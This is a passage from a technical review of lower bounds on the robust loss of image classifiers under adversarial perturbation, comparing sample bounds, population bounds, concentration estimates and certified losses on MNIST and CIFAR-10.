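| Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019 | MNIST, 3s and 7s | 2,000 | ℓ∞ | almost always 0 below ε = 0.5, then 1/2 |
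| Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10, cats and horses | 2,000 | ℓ∞ | 0 up to ε = 0.2 |
| Pydi and Jog, 2021 | CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | 5,000 | ℓ∞ | 0 up to at least ε = 40/255 (0.16) |
| Pydi and Jog, 2021 | CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | 5,000 | ℓ2 | 0 at ε = 3 |
| Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021 | MNIST, 3s and 7s | 5,000 | ℓ2 | 0 up to about ε = 3 |
| Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-10, cats and horses | 5,000 | ℓ2 | 0 up to about ε = 4 |
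| Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021 | Fashion-MNIST, dresses and sneakers | 5,000 | ℓ2 | cross-entropy 0.305 at ε = 4.6 and 0.401 at ε = 5 |
| Dai and colleagues, 2023 | MNIST, 1s, 4s and 7s | 1,000 | ℓ2 | 0.088 at ε = 3 and 0.228 at ε = 3.5 |

García Trillos and colleagues computed bounds for all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10 at once, but with only 100 images per class. Their budgets appear to be in units where pixel values run from 0 to 255. On the 0–1 scale, their Euclidean curves cover budgets from about 2.7 to 5.1 for MNIST and from about 3.9 to 10.8 for CIFAR-10. The bound rises to about 0.6 over these ranges.

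The distances between images explain where the Euclidean curves begin to rise. Dai and colleagues measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. The average ranges from 4.3 for the 1s to 7.1 for the 0s in MNIST, and from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks in CIFAR-10. An image has its first conflict when the budget reaches half its distance to the nearest image of another class, which is typically 2.2 to 3.5 for digits and 4.1 to 5.5 for photographs.

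The jump at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 has a simpler cause. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can beat guessing. At this budget, the population bound is known exactly and equals the sample bound. Most pixels in a scanned digit are nearly black or nearly white, so two different digits almost always have some pixel that is dark in one and bright in the other. The sample bound for MNIST is therefore still about zero just below this budget.

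### Comparing datasets and classes

In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues noted that an attacker needs a much larger Euclidean budget to reduce every classifier to guessing on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. They inferred that the classes in CIFAR-10 are better separated.

This inference does not account for the size of the images. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 coordinates and an MNIST digit has 784, and every coordinate in which two images differ adds to the distance between them. Averaged over the ten classes, the nearest image of another class is 9.5 away in CIFAR-10 and 6.0 away in MNIST. Dividing by the square root of the number of coordinates gives a typical difference per coordinate of 0.17 for the photographs and 0.21 for the digits, so by this measure the photographs are closer together. Neither comparison shows which dataset has the higher population bound.

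Dai and colleagues also computed the two-class bound for every pair of classes. In MNIST at a budget of 3, the pairs 4–9 and 7–9, which look alike, have by far the highest bounds. In CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, the highest bound is for birds and deer, and the bounds for bird–frog and frog–deer are also high. Cats and dogs are not among the highest pairs, although they are harder for a person to tell apart. Conflicts between photographs therefore seem to depend less on their subjects than on properties such as contrast, because two low-contrast pictures with similar colours are close in pixel distance whatever they show.

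A large number of conflicts does not imply a high bound, because a few images can account for all of them, and the best classifier can label only those few poorly. On the full CIFAR-10 training set at a budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found 3 million conflicting sets of three images and 10 million sets of four, but including them did not change the bound. In each conflicting set, at least one image has a q of at most 1/2, where q is the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under attack. If the bound is 0.01, at most 1,000 of the 50,000 training images can have such a low q under the best classifier, so every conflicting set must contain at least one of those images.

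### What happens with more images

In 2021, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the lower bound on adversarial loss rose with sample size in all three datasets and for every pair of classes they tried: 3 and 7, 1 and 9, and 2 and 8.

Dai and colleagues give exact figures for telling apart the digits 1, 4 and 7. The full training set has about 6,300 images per class, and the test set about 1,000.

| Euclidean budget | 1,000 training images per class | Test set | Full training set |
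|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.0020 | 0.0025 | 0.0045 |
| 2.5 | 0.0193 | 0.0149 | 0.0260 |
| 3.0 | 0.0877 | 0.0773 | 0.1098 |
| 3.5 | 0.2283 | 0.2181 | 0.2587 |
| 4.0 | 0.4083 | 0.3987 | not computed |

The two smaller samples give similar values, and the full training set gives a higher one at every budget where all three are available. At a budget of 2, the bound roughly doubles when the number of images increases about sixfold. If no two conflicts shared an image, the bound would also have grown about sixfold. The slower growth is consistent with a few images having many conflicts.

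These figures do not show where the rise would stop. The two smaller samples give closely matching bounds because they are the same size and so have roughly the same bias.

We can draw firm conclusions about the population from the positive values. The correction from McDiarmid's inequality is about 0.009 for the full training set, so with 95% confidence at each budget, every classifier has a robust loss of at least 0.10 at a budget of 3 and at least 0.25 at a budget of 3.5. At a budget of 2, the correction is larger than the bound, so we can't conclude anything about the population. This calculation treats the digits as independent draws, but about 250 people each wrote many of the training digits, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

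### Bounds for images with added noise

Pydi and Jog recognized that the zeros at high budgets may not hold for the true distributions, because they considered it unreasonable to expect a perfectly robust classifier under very strong attacks. To get positive values, they replaced each image with a cloud of normally distributed noise centred on it. The smoothed data have some practical interest because researchers often add such noise to training data.

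Their calculation first pairs the images of the two classes, using the best matching for the original data. It then applies the exact formula for two Gaussian distributions to the Gaussian clouds around each pair of images. The average over all pairs is a lower bound on the loss for the smoothed dataset, because this pairing gives one possible attack but perhaps not the best. For CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean budget of 3, the bound is 0.25, compared with 0 for the original images. This result uses noise with a standard deviation of half the mean distance between images of different classes.

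Most of this 0.25 comes from the noise. The centres of two typical clouds are two standard deviations apart, which gives an error rate of about Q(1) = 0.16 even with no attacker. The reported value also implies noise with a standard deviation of roughly 9 in every pixel value, since Q(1 − 3/σ) is 0.25 when σ is about 9.2. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so a person looking at such a picture would see only static.

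Pydi and Jog describe 0.25 as a limit for any algorithm, even one trained with this noise, but it applies only if the test images are noisy too. On the original images in the sample, a classifier that memorizes them still has zero robust loss at a budget of 3. The smoothed value is therefore neither a lower bound for photographs nor an estimate of their population bound.

### Do training methods fall short of the optimum?

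We can validly compare a network's robust loss on its training images with the sample bound for those images, because both are computed on the same finite dataset. The difference is the fitting gap, and the population bound does not matter for this comparison.

By this comparison, training methods often fall short. In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues trained networks on attacked images and measured their robust loss on the same data. Training stopped converging beyond a Euclidean budget of 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. They suspected that, at these budgets, the attack moves much of the data close to the decision boundary. For CIFAR-10, conflicts between training images cannot be the reason. The sample bound stays at zero up to a budget of about 4, so a classifier with no errors on the attacked training images existed even at budgets where training failed to find it.

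The shortfall is larger with three classes. Dai and colleagues used 1,000 photographs each of planes, birds and ships, and trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that uses the network's own predictions on clean images as targets. The network's error rate stayed near 0.6 at a budget where the sample bound is close to zero, compared with 0.67 for always giving the same answer.

Dai and colleagues tried two remedies. Larger networks improved the fit only at a budget of 1, the smallest they tested. They also tried removing the training images that even the optimal classifier cannot always label correctly, hoping the rest would be easier to learn. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3, this raised the error rate on the full training set from 0.57 to 0.64.

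A third remedy worked better. Calculating the cross-entropy bound also gives the best output for each training image, which can be uncertain, such as "70% dress". In 2021, Bhagoji and colleagues trained on these outputs instead of the usual labels, which assign 100% to the true class. For some images with many conflicts, the best output gives the wrong class a higher probability, so they set a minimum probability for the true class. The table gives the robust cross-entropy on Fashion-MNIST.

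| Euclidean budget | Sample bound | Usual labels, training | Usual labels, test | Soft labels, training | Soft labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.305 | 0.349 | 0.348 | 0.326 | 0.331 |
| 5.0 | 0.401 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 0.419 | 0.420 |

The soft labels removed about half of the fitting gap at a budget of 4.6 and nearly two thirds of it at 5.0. The loss on new images also fell. Here the sample bound correctly showed that the loss could be reduced, and its solution helped reduce it.

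These shortfalls may be larger than they look. Researchers measure robust loss by running an attack, and if the attack misses the worst x′ for some images, the measured loss is too low. This probably happened in the 2021 paper, where a ResNet-50 network had a training loss of 0.387 on Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 5, below the sample bound of 0.401. No classifier can have a loss below the bound, so at least one of the two numbers is wrong. The error is more likely in the measured loss, because the bound was calculated exactly.

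At this budget, the gap between the two bounds is probably small. The population bound cannot exceed the true robust loss of any classifier, and the network trained with soft labels had a measured test loss of 0.420. If the attack on that network was close to the worst case, the population bound is at most about 0.42. The sample bound is 0.401, and sample bounds are too low on average. A gap of around 0.02 is plausible, but the ResNet-50 result shows that the measurements can be off by this much.

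### Comparing test loss with a training bound

For CIFAR-10, the same kind of comparison is uninformative. The network that Bhagoji and colleagues trained at a budget of 1 in 2021 fitted its training photographs perfectly, but its accuracy under attack on new photographs was just above 50%. At a budget of 2, accuracy fell below 50%. Bhagoji and colleagues describe this performance as very far from the optimal loss bound of zero.

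The optimal loss of zero applies only to the training images. With two equally frequent classes, an error rate just under 1/2 is compatible with a population bound anywhere from 0 up to that rate. At a budget of 2, the network did worse than a classifier that always outputs "cat", which has a loss of 1/2. The part of the network's loss above 1/2 was therefore certainly avoidable, but the rest may not have been.

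Dai and colleagues make a similar comparison with networks from a public leaderboard that ranks them by certified loss, a proven upper limit on a network's robust loss. At a budget of 2, the best certified loss was 0.44 for MNIST and 0.8 for CIFAR-10. At smaller budgets, it was 0.27 for MNIST (ε = 1.52) and 0.6 for CIFAR-10 (ε = 1). They compare each of these values with a sample bound of zero.

The bound of zero for MNIST at a budget of 2 is slightly too low. On the full training set, the bound for the digits 1, 4 and 7 alone is 0.0045, and these digits make up 31% of the images, so the bound for all ten classes is at least 0.0014. A larger problem is that comparing a certified loss with a training bound doesn't show why they differ. The proof may be loose, the network may fit its training data badly or fail to generalize, and part of the loss may be unavoidable for any classifier.

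A good fit to the training data doesn't ensure a low test loss. Two of the network variants that Bhagoji and colleagues trained on MNIST at a budget of 3 had almost the same training loss, 0.106 and 0.103, but their test losses were 0.236 and 0.348, respectively.

Robust training has improved since these experiments. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% accuracy under attack on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The remaining loss of 0.26 is still far above the sample bound of zero, and we cannot tell from that bound how much of the loss better training could remove.

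### Do well-separated images prove that a robust classifier exists?

When the sample bound is zero, no two sampled images of different classes are within 2ε of each other. In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues concluded from their ℓ∞ results that the image datasets are very well separated and that good classifiers exist for them.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) develop this argument in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They measure the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two training images of different classes. It is 0.737 for MNIST and 0.212 for CIFAR-10, while the usual perturbation budgets are 0.1 and 0.031. They also prove that if the classes of a distribution are more than 2ε apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at budget ε. Its output changes gradually enough that a perturbation within the budget cannot change its prediction. They conclude that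 robustness need not reduce accuracy, and that the trade-off seen in practice results from current training methods.

Their best evidence comes from images outside the training set. The smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class is 0.812 for MNIST and 0.220 for CIFAR-10, so the separation is not limited to one fixed set of images.

However, the theorem requires separated distributions, and the measurements were made on sampled images. In high dimension, sampled points can be far apart even when their distributions overlap, as Bhagoji and colleagues found with Gaussian data in 2021. Using test images does not solve this problem, because they are also samples and are just as likely to be far from the others.

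The random pictures with coin-flip labels from the earlier example pass the same test, although no classifier can beat guessing on them. With 5,000 pictures per class, there are 25 million pairs from different classes. If each picture has 3,072 random numbers, as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph, the probability that two pictures differ by at most t in every number is (1 − (1 − t)²)^3072, which is one in 25 million at t ≈ 0.93. The closest pair is therefore about 0.93 apart, so by this measure the random pictures are better separated than either real dataset.

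The smallest distance also depends on the number of images. Adding images can reduce it but not increase it, so a value measured on 50,000 photographs is an upper limit on the distance for any larger collection that includes them, and for the distribution they were drawn from.

Supporters of the separation argument can reasonably reply that photographs, unlike random numbers, show things people recognize. A change of 8/255 per pixel is hard to see. If people label nearly all photographs correctly despite any attack within this limit, then human judgment is a classifier with low robust loss, and the population bound can be no higher than that loss. This reasoning doesn't rely on distances between sampled images.

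The estimate of the population bound relies on how well people classify attacked images, and they may do worse than one might expect. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images that an attack had altered to fool their best network. They estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer match their original labels. An attack aimed at people instead of a network might reduce their accuracy further, but an ideal classifier might use cues that people miss. The population bound for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 could therefore be close to zero or around 0.1, and the sample bound is zero either way.

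The reply also weakens as the budget grows. At an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255, where Pydi and Jog still find a sample bound of zero for cats and dogs, the attacker can change every pixel by up to 16% of its range. At 0.5, the attacker can erase the image completely. For small budgets, the case that a good robust classifier exists is fairly strong, but it rests on human vision rather than the measured distances.

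### Can the bound guide the choice of budget?

Anyone who trains a network on attacked images has to choose a budget for the attacks. A larger budget makes the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. Trying many budgets takes a lot of computation, because each requires a full round of adversarial training. García Trillos and colleagues therefore suggest using lower bounds to choose the budget. They consider a lowest possible loss of 20% extremely large and a sign that one should train with a smaller budget.

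Suppose a researcher uses this rule to pick the largest budget at which the bound is at most 20%. Because the sample bound is too low on average, its curve tends to reach 20% at a larger budget than the population curve does. The researcher then picks a budget that is too large.

For the digits 1, 4 and 7, adding data has a modest effect. Interpolation between the values Dai and colleagues report shows the bound reaching 20% at a budget of about 3.40 with 1,000 images per class and about 3.30 with the full training set. The population curve probably reaches 20% at an even smaller budget, but these data don't show how much smaller.

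The error can be large in high dimensions. In the earlier Gaussian example with 100 dimensions and 5,000 points per class, the population bound reaches 20% at a budget of 1.16, but the average sample bound is still at most 0.2% at a budget of 5. The rule would therefore select a budget above 5, although no classifier can beat guessing at any budget above 2.

For CIFAR-10, the rule would permit a Euclidean budget of at least 4 for cats and horses. In the 2021 experiments, the trained network's accuracy was already below 50% at a budget of 2. A budget of 4 could still be right if much better training methods exist, but the sample bound provides no evidence for that.

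Small samples make the problem worse. García Trillos and colleagues used 100 images per class, partly because the computation is slow for larger samples. When conflicts are rare and few of them share an image, the bound computed from 100 images per class is on average about a fiftieth of the bound from 5,000. In real datasets, images with many conflicts reduce this difference, as the MNIST figures show, but don't remove it.

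A researcher can use a high sample bound to reject a budget, but a low one is not a reason to accept the budget. If the sample bound exceeds 20% by more than the statistical correction, the population bound also exceeds 20%, with the stated confidence. For the digits 1, 4 and 7, this rules out a budget of 3.5, at which every classifier has a robust loss of about 25% or more.

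## Can the population bound be estimated in other ways?

Matching uses only the distances between sampled points. An estimate can come closer to L*(ε) by also using an assumption about the distribution, or by giving a range instead of a single value. Its reliability then depends on whether the assumption holds and, if it doesn't, whether the estimate is too high or too low.

### Assuming a formula for the data

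Someone who knows the form of the distribution only has to estimate its parameters. In the earlier Gaussian example, the classes have means μ and −μ and covariance I, with d = 100, ‖μ‖ = 2 and 5,000 points per class. At a budget of ε = 1, matching gives a lower bound of zero, although the population bound Q(‖μ‖ − ε) is 0.159. The formula for the population bound has only one unknown, the length of μ.

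One way to estimate the bound is to reverse the sign of every B point, so that all 10,000 points have mean μ, and average them. Each coordinate of the average has variance 1/(2n), so its squared length exceeds that of μ by d/(2n) = 0.01 on average. Subtracting 0.01 gives a value near 4, so the estimated length is near 2 and the estimated loss is near 0.159. The loss estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.002.

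The correction matters more when data are scarce. With 50 points per class, the squared length is too large by 1, and the uncorrected estimate of the loss is about 0.108. This estimate is too low because sampling noise makes the classes look farther apart than they are. The corrected estimate is typically within about 0.03 of the true value, even with fewer points per class than dimensions.

If the assumed formula is wrong, the estimate can err in either direction. Rotate the axes so that μ lies along the first coordinate, and suppose that this coordinate is not normally distributed but is 1 or 3 with equal probability for class A, and −1 or −3 with equal probability for class B. The means and covariances are the same as before, so the method still gives 0.136 at a budget of 0.9 and 0.159 at a budget of 1. The true bound is 0 at a budget of 0.9, because the nearest points of the two classes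 are 2 apart and the attacker can close only 1.8 of that distance. At a budget of 1, the true bound is 0.25, because the attacker can merge the A points at 1 with the B points at −1, which make up half of each class.

A histogram of the first coordinate would expose this mistake. For photographs, nobody has even a roughly correct formula, and any proposed formula could be wrong in too many ways to check them all.

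### Fitting a density

A more flexible approach is to estimate the density of each class from the data and compute the bound for the estimated densities. Kernel density estimation estimates a density by centering a narrow probability distribution on every sampled point and averaging these distributions. Each one could be, for instance, a normal distribution with standard deviation h in each coordinate, where h is called the bandwidth.

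In high dimension, the result depends heavily on the bandwidth h. As h shrinks to zero, the fitted distribution and its bound approach the sample and the sample bound. When h is very large, the clouds make the classes overlap regardless of the data. In the Gaussian example at a budget of 1, a bandwidth of 1 makes the clouds as wide as the classes themselves but still gives a bound below 0.001, while a bandwidth of 10 gives about 0.46. Some bandwidth in between gives the correct value of 0.159, but choosing it would require already knowing that value.

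*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* applies density estimates to adversarial loss. It first fits a density to each class and spreads it evenly over the attack region, which is equivalent to adding uniformly random noise within the budget. It then assigns each location to the class that is now most likely there. Finally, it counts a noisy input as an error if it lies within ε of a border between classes or if its label is not the most likely one. The paper presents one minus this error rate as the highest robust accuracy any classifier can reach. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, this limit is 67.49%, while the best certified accuracy in 2023 was 62.84%.

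This value is not a ceiling on accuracy, because a ceiling requires a number that is at most L*(ε) and the total is at least L*(ε) for the fitted density. The total is the robust loss of one classifier on noisy data. No classifier can beat the population bound for the noisy data, and adding noise cannot lower that bound, as explained earlier.

For example, suppose every A input is at 0, every B input is at 2.2, and the budget is 1. A classifier with a threshold at 1.1 makes no errors under attack. The method, however, spreads class A over the interval from −1 to 1 and class B over the interval from 1.2 to 3.2. It then counts all noisy inputs between 0.2 and 2 as errors, which is 40% of them, and so gives a ceiling of 60%. In effect, it applies the budget twice, once when spreading the inputs and again when measuring their distance from the border.

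Measurements on CIFAR-10 also cast doubt on the ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that reached 74% accuracy under attack at 8/255, and a network's robust accuracy at 2/255 is at least as high as at 8/255. If 67.49% were a true ceiling at 2/255, their attack must have missed errors on more than 6% of the images.

The spreading step alone gives a valid lower bound for the fitted density, because the attacker can choose to add random noise within the budget. The paper tests this on Moons, a synthetic dataset of two crescents in the plane with known densities. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15, spreading raises the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%, and the full method gives 14.28%. The population bound for Moons therefore lies between 9.24% and 14.28%.

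This lower bound is weak in high dimension because random noise hardly ever points in the most harmful direction. In the Gaussian example, noise spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 raises the Bayes error only from 0.0228 to 0.0233, while the best attack within the same radius raises the loss to 0.159. For the image datasets, the bandwidth also has an unknown effect on the bound, and the paper's main text does not state which bandwidth it used.

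In a follow-up paper, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, Zhang and Sun (2024) relax the requirement on the classifier. They count an input as a success if the classifier labels it correctly and gives the same label to all but a share κ of the points around it. They prove that the best classifier under this rule gives each input the label it most often gives to the surrounding points, and that the highest possible accuracy rises with κ.

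Every input that withstands all attacks also passes this looser test, so the lowest loss under this rule is at most L*(ε), and it can be much smaller. In the Gaussian example with κ = 0.1, a linear classifier achieves a loss of about 0.03, because a random perturbation of length 1 typically shifts an input by only 0.1 along the direction the classifier uses. A low loss under this rule is therefore no evidence that the population bound is low.

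Generative models, which turn random numbers into artificial images, are another way to fit a distribution. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) describes earlier work by Fawzi and colleagues, who measured how smoothly generators for CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers respond to changes in their random inputs. If a small change in those inputs changes the image only slightly, an attacker who can make only modest changes to an image can still reach many others that the generator produces. Fawzi and colleagues used this to derive approximate upper limits on any classifier's robustness.

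Prescott and colleagues point out that such limits apply to the generated images, which may differ from real ones. If each class of generated images is within W∞ distance r of the real class, the inequalities from the section on sample size apply, and the generator's curve matches the real curve with a horizontal error of at most r. But r is as hard to estimate from samples as the original quantity. The bound can be too low if the generator leaves out unusual or ambiguous images, and too high if it produces blurred images or puts images in the wrong class.

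### Measuring how fast an error region grows

Another line of research avoids modelling the distribution by asking a different question. Suppose a classifier has an ordinary error rate of α. The inputs that it mislabels form a region E with probability α. An attacker who looks for a mislabelled point near the original input succeeds on every input within ε of E. If even the most compact regions grow quickly when one expands them by ε, every classifier with an error rate of α is vulnerable. Mathematicians call this property concentration of measure. The quantity to estimate is

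g(α, ε) = smallest probability of the expanded region, over all regions E with probability at least α

One minus g(α, ε) is called the intrinsic robustness.

This research uses the other definition of a wrong answer, based on the correct label at x′. Under this definition a perfect classifier has no robust loss, so the question only makes sense for classifiers with some minimum error rate α. Dai and colleagues note that the resulting bounds are therefore not comparable with theirs. The two definitions agree if no attack within the budget changes the correct label, but then the perfect classifier has no robust loss under either, so L*(ε) is zero.

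Computing g(α, ε) from a sample runs into the same problem as matching. A search over all regions can choose tiny balls around a share α of the sampled points. When the points are far apart, the expanded balls contain no further points, and the estimate is α. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) therefore restricts the search to a limited family of regions. It proves that if neither the regions nor their expanded versions are too complex, the share of sampled points in each region is close to that region's true probability, for the whole family at once. When the researchers tried regions defined by neural networks, for which they had no such guarantee, the results were much worse on new data than on the training data.

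For ℓ∞ attacks, the error region is everything outside a set of T boxes. To place the boxes, the algorithm ranks the training images by the distance to their 50th-nearest neighbour and keeps those in the densest areas. It groups these images into T clusters and draws a box around each cluster. It then adjusts the number of images it keeps until the error region contains a share of about α of the training images. For Euclidean attacks, the region is a union of balls, which the algorithm places one at a time, each where it adds least to the expanded region.

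Prescott and colleagues instead use half-spaces, which consist of all points on one side of a flat boundary. For a normal distribution with covariance I and a Euclidean attacker, half-spaces are the regions that grow most slowly, by a classical theorem. They also make the calculation easy, because expanding the half-space wᵀx + b ≤ 0 by an ℓ∞ budget of ε gives another half-space, wᵀx + b ≤ ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. Their algorithm looks for directions w in which the data vary a lot and ‖w‖₁ is small. It derives candidates from the principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and chooses b so that the half-space contains a share α of the data.

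The half-space method was tested on 30,000 points from a normal distribution in 784 dimensions, for which the exact answer is known. With α = 0.5 and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, it gave an estimate of 84.18%, close to the true value of 84.13%. Every region the box method found expanded to 100%. For α = 0.05, the half-space method needed about 1,000 points to come within 0.01 of the true value.

The next table gives the share of test data in the region before and after the expansion.

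| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, 784 dimensions, ε = 1 | 6.21% → 89.75% | 5.20% → 26.37% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 6.13% → 17.46% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

Each result is an example of a region that grows slowly, so it gives an upper limit on g(α, ε), up to sampling error. This much robustness is attainable, at least for someone who knows the correct label of every input and could build a classifier with exactly that error region. The result doesn't rule out greater robustness, because a region outside the family might grow even more slowly.

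The change from boxes to half-spaces shows how much this matters. Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their MNIST estimate with a trained network that had the same ordinary error rate. The network's loss under attack was 10.70% and their estimate of the lowest achievable loss was 8.28%, so they inferred that the network was close to the limit. Half-spaces later brought the estimate below 2%. Their corresponding figures for CIFAR-10 were 52.96% for the network and 29.21% for the estimate. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure does not explain why networks are so vulnerable on these datasets. Their results support this, since the conclusion only requires examples of regions that grow slowly.

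However, the results do not show that L*(ε) is small. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, explain why using an example with two Gaussian clusters, where the label depends only on which side of the midpoint an input lies. The region that grows most slowly is a half-space at the far end of one cluster. No sensible learning method would produce a classifier with this error region, because it would get the easiest inputs wrong and all the difficult ones near the midpoint right.

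Suppose the clusters have covariance I, each mean is at distance 2 from the midpoint, and the attacker has a Euclidean budget of 1. For α = 0.01, the best region expands to a probability of 0.073. But under the definition used for L*(ε), the attacker can move inputs across the midpoint, and the population bound is 0.157. As α approaches zero, the expanded region's probability also approaches zero, while the population bound stays the same.

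Zhang and Evans try to make the estimate more realistic by requiring the error region to contain ambiguous inputs. They use CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The label uncertainty of an image is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share for any other label)

If 70% of people choose the official label "cat" and 20% choose "dog", the uncertainty is 0.5. More than 80% of the images have an uncertainty below 0.1. The images that leading robust networks misclassify average between 0.17 and 0.23. Zhang and Evans therefore search only for regions with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17, again with a limited family of shapes.

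For an ordinary error rate of 8% and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this lowers the estimated maximum robustness on CIFAR-10 from about 90% to about 82%. The best trained network at the time reached 66% under attack. The 82% is not a proven upper bound, because the search may have missed a better region and the threshold of 0.17 describes the mistakes of existing networks, which a better classifier might not make.

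### A range with two valid ends

Instead of estimating L*(ε) by a single number, one can bound it from both sides. The sample bound minus the margin from McDiarmid's inequality gives the lower end. Any fixed classifier gives an upper end, because its robust loss on the population cannot be lower than L*(ε). The exact robust loss of a neural network is usually too hard to compute, but its certified loss on fresh inputs can take its place. With m such inputs and for any δ, the following inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

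L*(ε) ≤ certified loss + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

This margin is about 0.012 for 10,000 test images and δ = 0.05, or 0.055 if the researchers certify only 500 images. It assumes that they chose the classifier without using the test images. Picking the best entry from a public leaderboard slightly violates this assumption, since a high rank may be partly due to luck on those images.

For all ten classes of CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean budget of 1, the population bound lies between the sample bound of 0 and about 0.6, plus the margin. The 0.6 is the best certified loss in Dai and colleagues' comparison. This range is wide, but its upper end is below 0.9, the loss from always giving the same answer. The 0.6 dates from 2023, and any classifier with a lower certified loss on fresh images would reduce the upper end. For ℓ∞ attacks at 2/255, the certified accuracy of 62.84% from the same year gives an upper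 end of about 0.37.

A network's loss under an actual attack is often much lower than its certified loss, but it is not a valid upper limit on the population bound, because the attack may have missed errors. The 26% loss of Bartoldson and colleagues' network at a budget of 8/255 is good evidence that the population bound there is not far above 0.26, but only to the extent that the attack was close to the worst case.

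Better classifiers and tighter proofs can lower the upper end of the range, but they do not raise the lower end, which is the source of the difficulty in high dimension. In the Gaussian example, a linear classifier learned from the sample has a robust loss of about 0.159. The exact robust loss of a linear classifier on each input is easy to compute, so 10,000 fresh points are enough to establish that L*(1) is at most about 0.171. The lower end stays at zero. The true value is near the top of this range, but one cannot tell that from the calculation.

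Ambiguous labels can raise the lower end slightly, because L*(ε) is never below the Bayes error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* reports Bayes errors between 3.1% and 5.2% for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. If these values are right, the lower end for CIFAR-10 rises from 0 to at least 0.03. Such estimates usually treat disagreement among human labellers as uncertainty in the image itself, so careless labelling would make the estimates too high.

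### What the collision probability can tell us

The collision probability p(ε) is much easier to estimate than the population bound. The share of sampled A–B pairs that conflict is an unbiased estimate of it, and 100 points per class give 10,000 pairs. When the budget is too small for any sampled pair to conflict, one can sometimes extrapolate p(ε) from larger budgets, since it often falls roughly as a power of ε.

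It also gives a lower bound on L*(ε). Bhagoji and colleagues' transport theorem allows any plan for pairing the classes, and the simplest plan pairs each A point with B points at random. A share p(ε) of these pairs is in conflict, so for two equally frequent classes

p(ε)/2 ≤ L*(ε) ≤ 1/2

When p(ε) is large, the range is narrow. In the Gaussian example at a budget of 1, it runs from about 10^−67 to 0.5.

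Both ends of the range are possible for the same p(ε). Suppose every B point is at one location, a share p of the A points is there too, and all other A points are far away. A classifier that answers B at that location and A elsewhere misclassifies only that share of the A points, so L*(ε) = p/2. In the earlier example with K cells, p is 1/K and L*(ε) is 1/2. If p = 0.001, the bound could therefore be 0.0005, as in the first case, or 0.5, as with a thousand cells, and a more precise estimate of p would not show which is correct.

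Dohmatob derives other lower bounds from simple summaries of the data. One uses only the distances of points from the centre of their class. Let D be the distance between the two centres and α(t) an upper limit on the probability that a point of either class is more than t from its own centre. Two points that are both within ε − D/2 of their centres are at most 2ε apart, so the attacker can make them collide. In the notation used here, this gives

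L*(ε) ≥ 1/2 − α(ε − D/2) for budgets of at least D/2

A modest sample is enough to estimate these distances. But in the Gaussian example, points typically lie about 10 from their centre, so this bound only becomes positive at a budget of about 12. By contrast, the true bound reaches 1/2 at a budget of 2.

Another of Dohmatob's bounds pairs points from the two populations as closely as possible instead of at random. If W is the root-mean-square distance between partners in the closest pairing, then L*(ε) is at least (1 − (W/2ε)²)/2. In the Gaussian example W is 4, so the bound is 0.28 at a budget of 3. However, estimating W from a sample brings back the original difficulty. With 5,000 points per class, even the nearest B point is typically at least 11 from a given A point, so the estimate of W is far too high and the bound is zero at every budget up to at least 5.5.

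The probability p(ε) does not measure how evenly the conflicts are distributed among points. If every point of either class has the same probability p of conflicting with a random point of the other class, L*(ε) is 1/2, however small p is. This is because the attacker can divide each A point's mass evenly among the B points within reach without giving any B point more than its share. But if a few points account for most of the conflicts, the best classifier can misclassify those points and label nearly all the others correctly.

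You can tell from a sample how evenly conflicts are distributed only when typical points have several conflicts each, which requires n·p(ε) to be well above 1. With a thousand cells, this takes about 10,000 points per class, and the average sample bound has already risen to 0.411 at that size.
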